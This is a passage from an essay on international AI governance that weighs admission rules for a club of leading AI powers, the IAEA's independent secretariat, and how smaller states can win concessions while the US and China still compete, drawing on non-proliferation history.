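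Admission rules decide whether a group of leaders stays closed. Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* describes a 2022 meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a club formed mainly by rich democracies, where members spent an inordinate amount of time trying and failing to persuade one member to admit another country. Italy blocked India's entry to the missile regime in the same way. Published conditions and a majority vote would prevent such vetoes, but under Forethought's plan the founders would have enough votes to exclude a willing applicant or declare a country out of good standing.

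An independent staff could judge whether applicants met the conditions. Backovsky and Bryson credit much of the IAEA's legitimacy to its secretariat's autonomy and technical skill. In 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted Washington by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The United States invaded anyway, so an independent staff can establish the facts and still be unable to restrain the strongest member.

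For now, the outsiders' best protection is the rivalry between the leaders, because each leader wants their business and votes. Less than seven weeks after the signing in Shanghai, ministers from the G20 group of large economies agreed a statement on new technologies. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), presents the statement as the beginning of a better American offer, although China joined it too. If Washington and Beijing made a deal, they would have less reason to compete for other countries and might agree to restrict the free models that those countries use.

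Other states would do best to make their demands while the two leaders are still negotiating. Mexico, Italy and their allies won the Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament article and its 25-year term in the roughly ten months between the superpowers submitting identical drafts and the treaty's signing.
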